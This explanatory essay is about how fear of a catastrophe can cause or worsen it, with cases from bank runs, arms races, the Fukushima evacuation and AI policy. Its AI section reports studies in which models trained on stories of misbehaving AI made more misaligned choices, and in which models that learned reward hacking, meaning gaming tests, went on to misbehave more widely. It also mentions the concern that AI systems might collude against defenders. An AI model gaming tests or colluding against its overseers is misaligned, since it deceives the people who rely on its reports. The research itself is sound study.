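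One remedy is for the bank to announce that it will pay only the first 25 people who ask. The other 75 then know that their 1.81 is safe, so they don't run and the bank never has to turn anyone away. This works less well if the number of people with a real need for cash varies, because the limit may stop some of them from withdrawing. Government deposit insurance avoids that problem with a tax-backed promise to pay everyone. But it can bring complacency back, because insured depositors have little reason to care how their bank lends. Diamond warns that the guarantee may distort incentives if regulation is poor.

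Runs on real banks seldom come from fear alone. According to Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics*, they start when something casts doubt on the value of a bank's assets. In Diamond's example, if depositors learn that the projects will pay only 1.5, the tipping point falls from 56 withdrawals to 34, so a smaller scare is enough to start a run. If the projects will pay only 1.3, each depositor should withdraw regardless of what the others do, and telling them to stay calm would be bad advice. Bad news and panic combined at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. It had lost money on its bonds, most of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit, and customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day.

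### Countries that expect an attack

Suppose a country loses 100 if its rival strikes first, 60 if it strikes first itself, and nothing if neither strikes. It should strike if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 60%. Its rival makes the same calculation. Their expectations can prove correct either way, since neither strikes if both think an attack unlikely, but both try to strike first if each is sure the other is about to. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*.

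Buying weapons can have a similar but slower effect, which the political scientist John Herz named the "security dilemma" in 1950. A government arms because it is afraid, its neighbour thinks it is preparing to attack and arms too, and both end up poorer and no safer. In July 1914, Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia could finish mobilising its army. When Russia mobilised, partly as a precaution, German leaders had a reason to attack at once. Historians still disagree about whether fear or ambition played the larger part in the German decision.

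That disagreement matters because arming may provoke a frightened rival to attack but deter an ambitious one. Against an ambitious rival, weapons protect a country much as a seawall does, and complacency is again the danger. Critics of British policy in the 1930s say Britain was complacent in this way about Germany. A government usually can't be sure which kind of rival it has.

A country that fears an attack can choose precautions that protect it against both the attack and the risk that fear will lead one side to strike first. Missiles on submarines are hard to destroy in a surprise attack, so they reduce the advantage of striking first. If striking first reduced the harm the country suffered in a war only from 100 to 95, it would need to be more than 95% sure of an attack before striking first lowered its expected harm.

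### Do stories about bad AI make AI worse?

Language models learn from text that includes decades of fiction and research about AI that turns against people. Some researchers suspect that a model told to act as an AI assistant may imitate the AI in those texts and act against its developers' intentions. They call this "self-fulfilling misalignment".

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea by training small language models from scratch and varying only the text about AI in their training data. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems in difficult situations, misbehaving in one model's documents and behaving well in the other's. The researchers then gave each model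 thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. They had written documents to match only some of the scenarios, so that they could use the rest to test whether any effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover.

| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
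| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

What the models read clearly affected their answers, but the evidence that frightening text does damage is weaker than the evidence that reassuring text helps. Random choices would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% took the model from slightly better than chance to about chance. The rise also disappeared in the held-back scenarios. After the further training that developers use to make models helpful and safe, the model that had read about misbehaving AI did better than the one that had read ordinary text. However, adding such documents only near the end of the first stage of training left a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

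The fall after the researchers removed discussion of AI is better evidence for the worry. But the filter removed news, novels and research together, so we can't tell from the experiment whether safety warnings in particular did any harm. Many of the helpful documents also described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it. Developers could therefore keep the warnings and add examples of good behaviour. Adding such examples lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

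Tice and colleagues trained each version only once and used models far smaller than the leading ones. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well through a long task with real tools.

In experiments at Anthropic in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues looked at a narrower association. They studied models that had learned "reward hacking", or exploiting flaws in a test to score well without doing the task. Some of these models also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), ordinary safety training fixed this in chat-like conversations but not when the models worked on tasks by themselves. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers used documents to break the link between reward hacking and being bad. This suggests that the models had come to associate cheating with being a bad AI, and then behaved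 like one. However, Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AI did not stop a narrow fault from spreading in this way, so whether such documents work probably depends on the details of the text.

### Deaths from the precautions

The response to the Fukushima accident killed people, although fear could not have caused the meltdowns themselves. The Cato Institute (2020) published a summary of research by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, which puts deaths from the evacuation at an estimated 1,232. It lists no deaths directly attributable to radiation, with 130 projected in the long run.

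*Risks and benefits of evacuation in TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station* (2022) compares Fukushima with Miyagi and Iwate, two prefectures that radiation did not affect. Fukushima had more disaster-related deaths, which the paper attributes to declining health from inactivity during a long evacuation. About 90% of the dead were elderly.

These figures suggest that moving frail people in a hurry was more dangerous for many of them than staying a little longer would have been. They don't show that officials should have left everyone at home, since the projection of 130 is for a population that had mostly left. Complacency before the accident was also partly to blame, because officials who had thought a severe accident possible could have planned how to move care-home residents safely or protect them where they were.

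After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its other reactors and burned more fossil fuel. Electricity prices rose, people used less heating, and more of them died in cold weather. Extrapolating to the whole country, Neidell and colleagues estimate that higher prices probably killed more people in four years than the 1,362 killed by the accident and evacuation together. Counting only deaths, the shutdown was worthwhile only if it prevented an accident as deadly as Fukushima at least once every four years, which is far more often than such accidents happen.

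A fuller comparison would include the trillions of yen in compensation and the possibility of a worse accident, but also the air pollution from burning extra fossil fuel. The government could have kept the reactors closed and helped poorer households with their heating bills. The deaths are a reason to examine a precaution's side effects before choosing it, but they would count against the shutdown only if nobody could have prevented them more cheaply.

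Mueller and Stewart (2016), in *The curse of the Black Swan*, argue that the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, had such large consequences because of how the United States reacted. They compare the attacks with the 1985 bombing of an Air India flight from Canada, which killed 280 Canadians, about the same share of the population. Canada responded with tighter airport security and a police investigation. The United States invaded Afghanistan, which Mueller and Stewart thought likely from the start to kill more Americans than the attacks had. Americans also drove to avoid flying, which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated led to about 1,500 more road deaths than usual in the year after the attacks.

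Mueller and Stewart also think an extreme response is hard to reverse, because people keep treating a freak event as the first of many even when no more follow. But a quiet decade after heavy spending on security is hard to interpret, for the same reason as the quiet New Year of 2000. One of their own examples could support the opposite lesson, since the United States took 13 years to start X-raying all checked bags after a suitcase bomb destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988. That delay looks more like complacency than good sense. Mueller and Stewart also say that supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq used the attacks to pursue a plan they already had, so fear explains only part of that war.

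### Alarms that people stop answering

False alarms can make people less likely to respond to real ones, an effect safety researchers call alarm fatigue. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, most people answered alarms about as often as the alarms were real. If one alarm in four was real, they answered roughly a quarter of them. This is a poor strategy because they can't tell which alarms are real.

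A more sensitive alarm can therefore give less protection. Suppose an alarm detects 90% of fires and staff always respond. The manager replaces it with one that detects 99% but also goes off every day for no reason, so staff begin to ignore half the alarms. They now respond to just under 50% of fires. According to a passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a hospital program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases outside its developer's own tests and also overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

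The same problem limits the usefulness of the advice to treat every small error as a sign of something serious. An organisation that investigates 20 reports properly may learn more than one that collects 2,000 and skims them.

### Does fear of superintelligence weaken other defences?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think fear of AI could do unintended harm on a much larger scale. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades and under human control. It argues that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic policies based on the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would "make things much worse."

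The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (May 2026) argues mainly against nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful models in a few hands. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict more and more, including what researchers may publish. If it relied on that scarcity, one discovery that made training cheap could release those abilities into a society that had not prepared for them.

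They would rather make society resilient to attacks from any source, for example by paying people to report software flaws, helping hospitals and schools defend their computers, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They accept that some precaution is justified and that short delays can give defenders time. By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were calling resilience the most neglected defence and saying that it must become central (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026).

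The AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid AI progress, replies that it is surprised by the claim that governments can respond better to emergencies when powerful AI is everywhere. It asks whether a government could cut off money to terrorists more easily with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It also argues that spreading AI to defenders doesn't help if that AI is misaligned, since the attackers' and defenders' systems might cooperate.

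In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, and think only a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can prevent it. If they are right, the harms Narayanan and Kapoor describe are small by comparison.

The more harm a restriction does if AI turns out to be normal, the more likely a catastrophe has to be for the restriction to be worthwhile. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and a restriction would halve that. If the restriction does 10 units of harm when AI turns out to be normal, it is worthwhile at any probability of catastrophe above about 2%. If it does 100 units because it also leaves hospitals and power grids badly defended, the probability has to be above about 17%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has a sound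 basis for such probabilities. That is a fair criticism of precise estimates, but a government that refuses to restrict AI is also acting on a view of the risk.

The two sides are partly discussing different dangers. The case for resilience is strongest against people who misuse AI, because better-defended computers stop an attack whoever launches it, and much weaker against a superintelligence that could get round every defence. A government can also combine restrictions with resilience, for example by delaying a model and using the time to repair its hospitals' software. The two policies conflict when they compete for the same money and attention, or when a restriction keeps useful tools from defenders.

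### What the feared event depends on

One way to tell whether worrying will help is to ask what would happen to the danger if everyone stopped believing in it.

Some catastrophes, such as a run on a sound bank, depend on a loss of confidence, so the danger would disappear if everyone believed they could not happen. Public warnings about them are risky, and the best precautions remove the reason to panic, as deposit insurance does. Officials should still check that the bank is sound, because reassuring people about an unsound one only delays the loss.

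When the risk of a catastrophe depends on how rivals react, the effect of believing in it depends on what those rivals want. If a country reduced its defences, frightened rivals would relax, but ambitious ones might attack. When a country doesn't know which kind it faces, the safest choice is to take precautions that protect it without threatening its neighbour. A race between AI developers is similar in some ways. A company that fears a less careful competitor may hurry its own work, which gives the competitor a reason to hurry too.

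If the danger depends on physical safeguards, it would stay the same or grow as people neglected their precautions. Worry is then useful, provided the precautions it prompts prevent more deaths or financial losses than they cause.

Many dangers combine physical failures with harm caused by fear. A reactor accident depends on pumps and batteries, but the number of deaths afterwards also depends on whether frightened officials empty the nursing homes overnight. The plant's owner should worry about the batteries years in advance, and officials should decide before any accident which residents are safer staying where they are.
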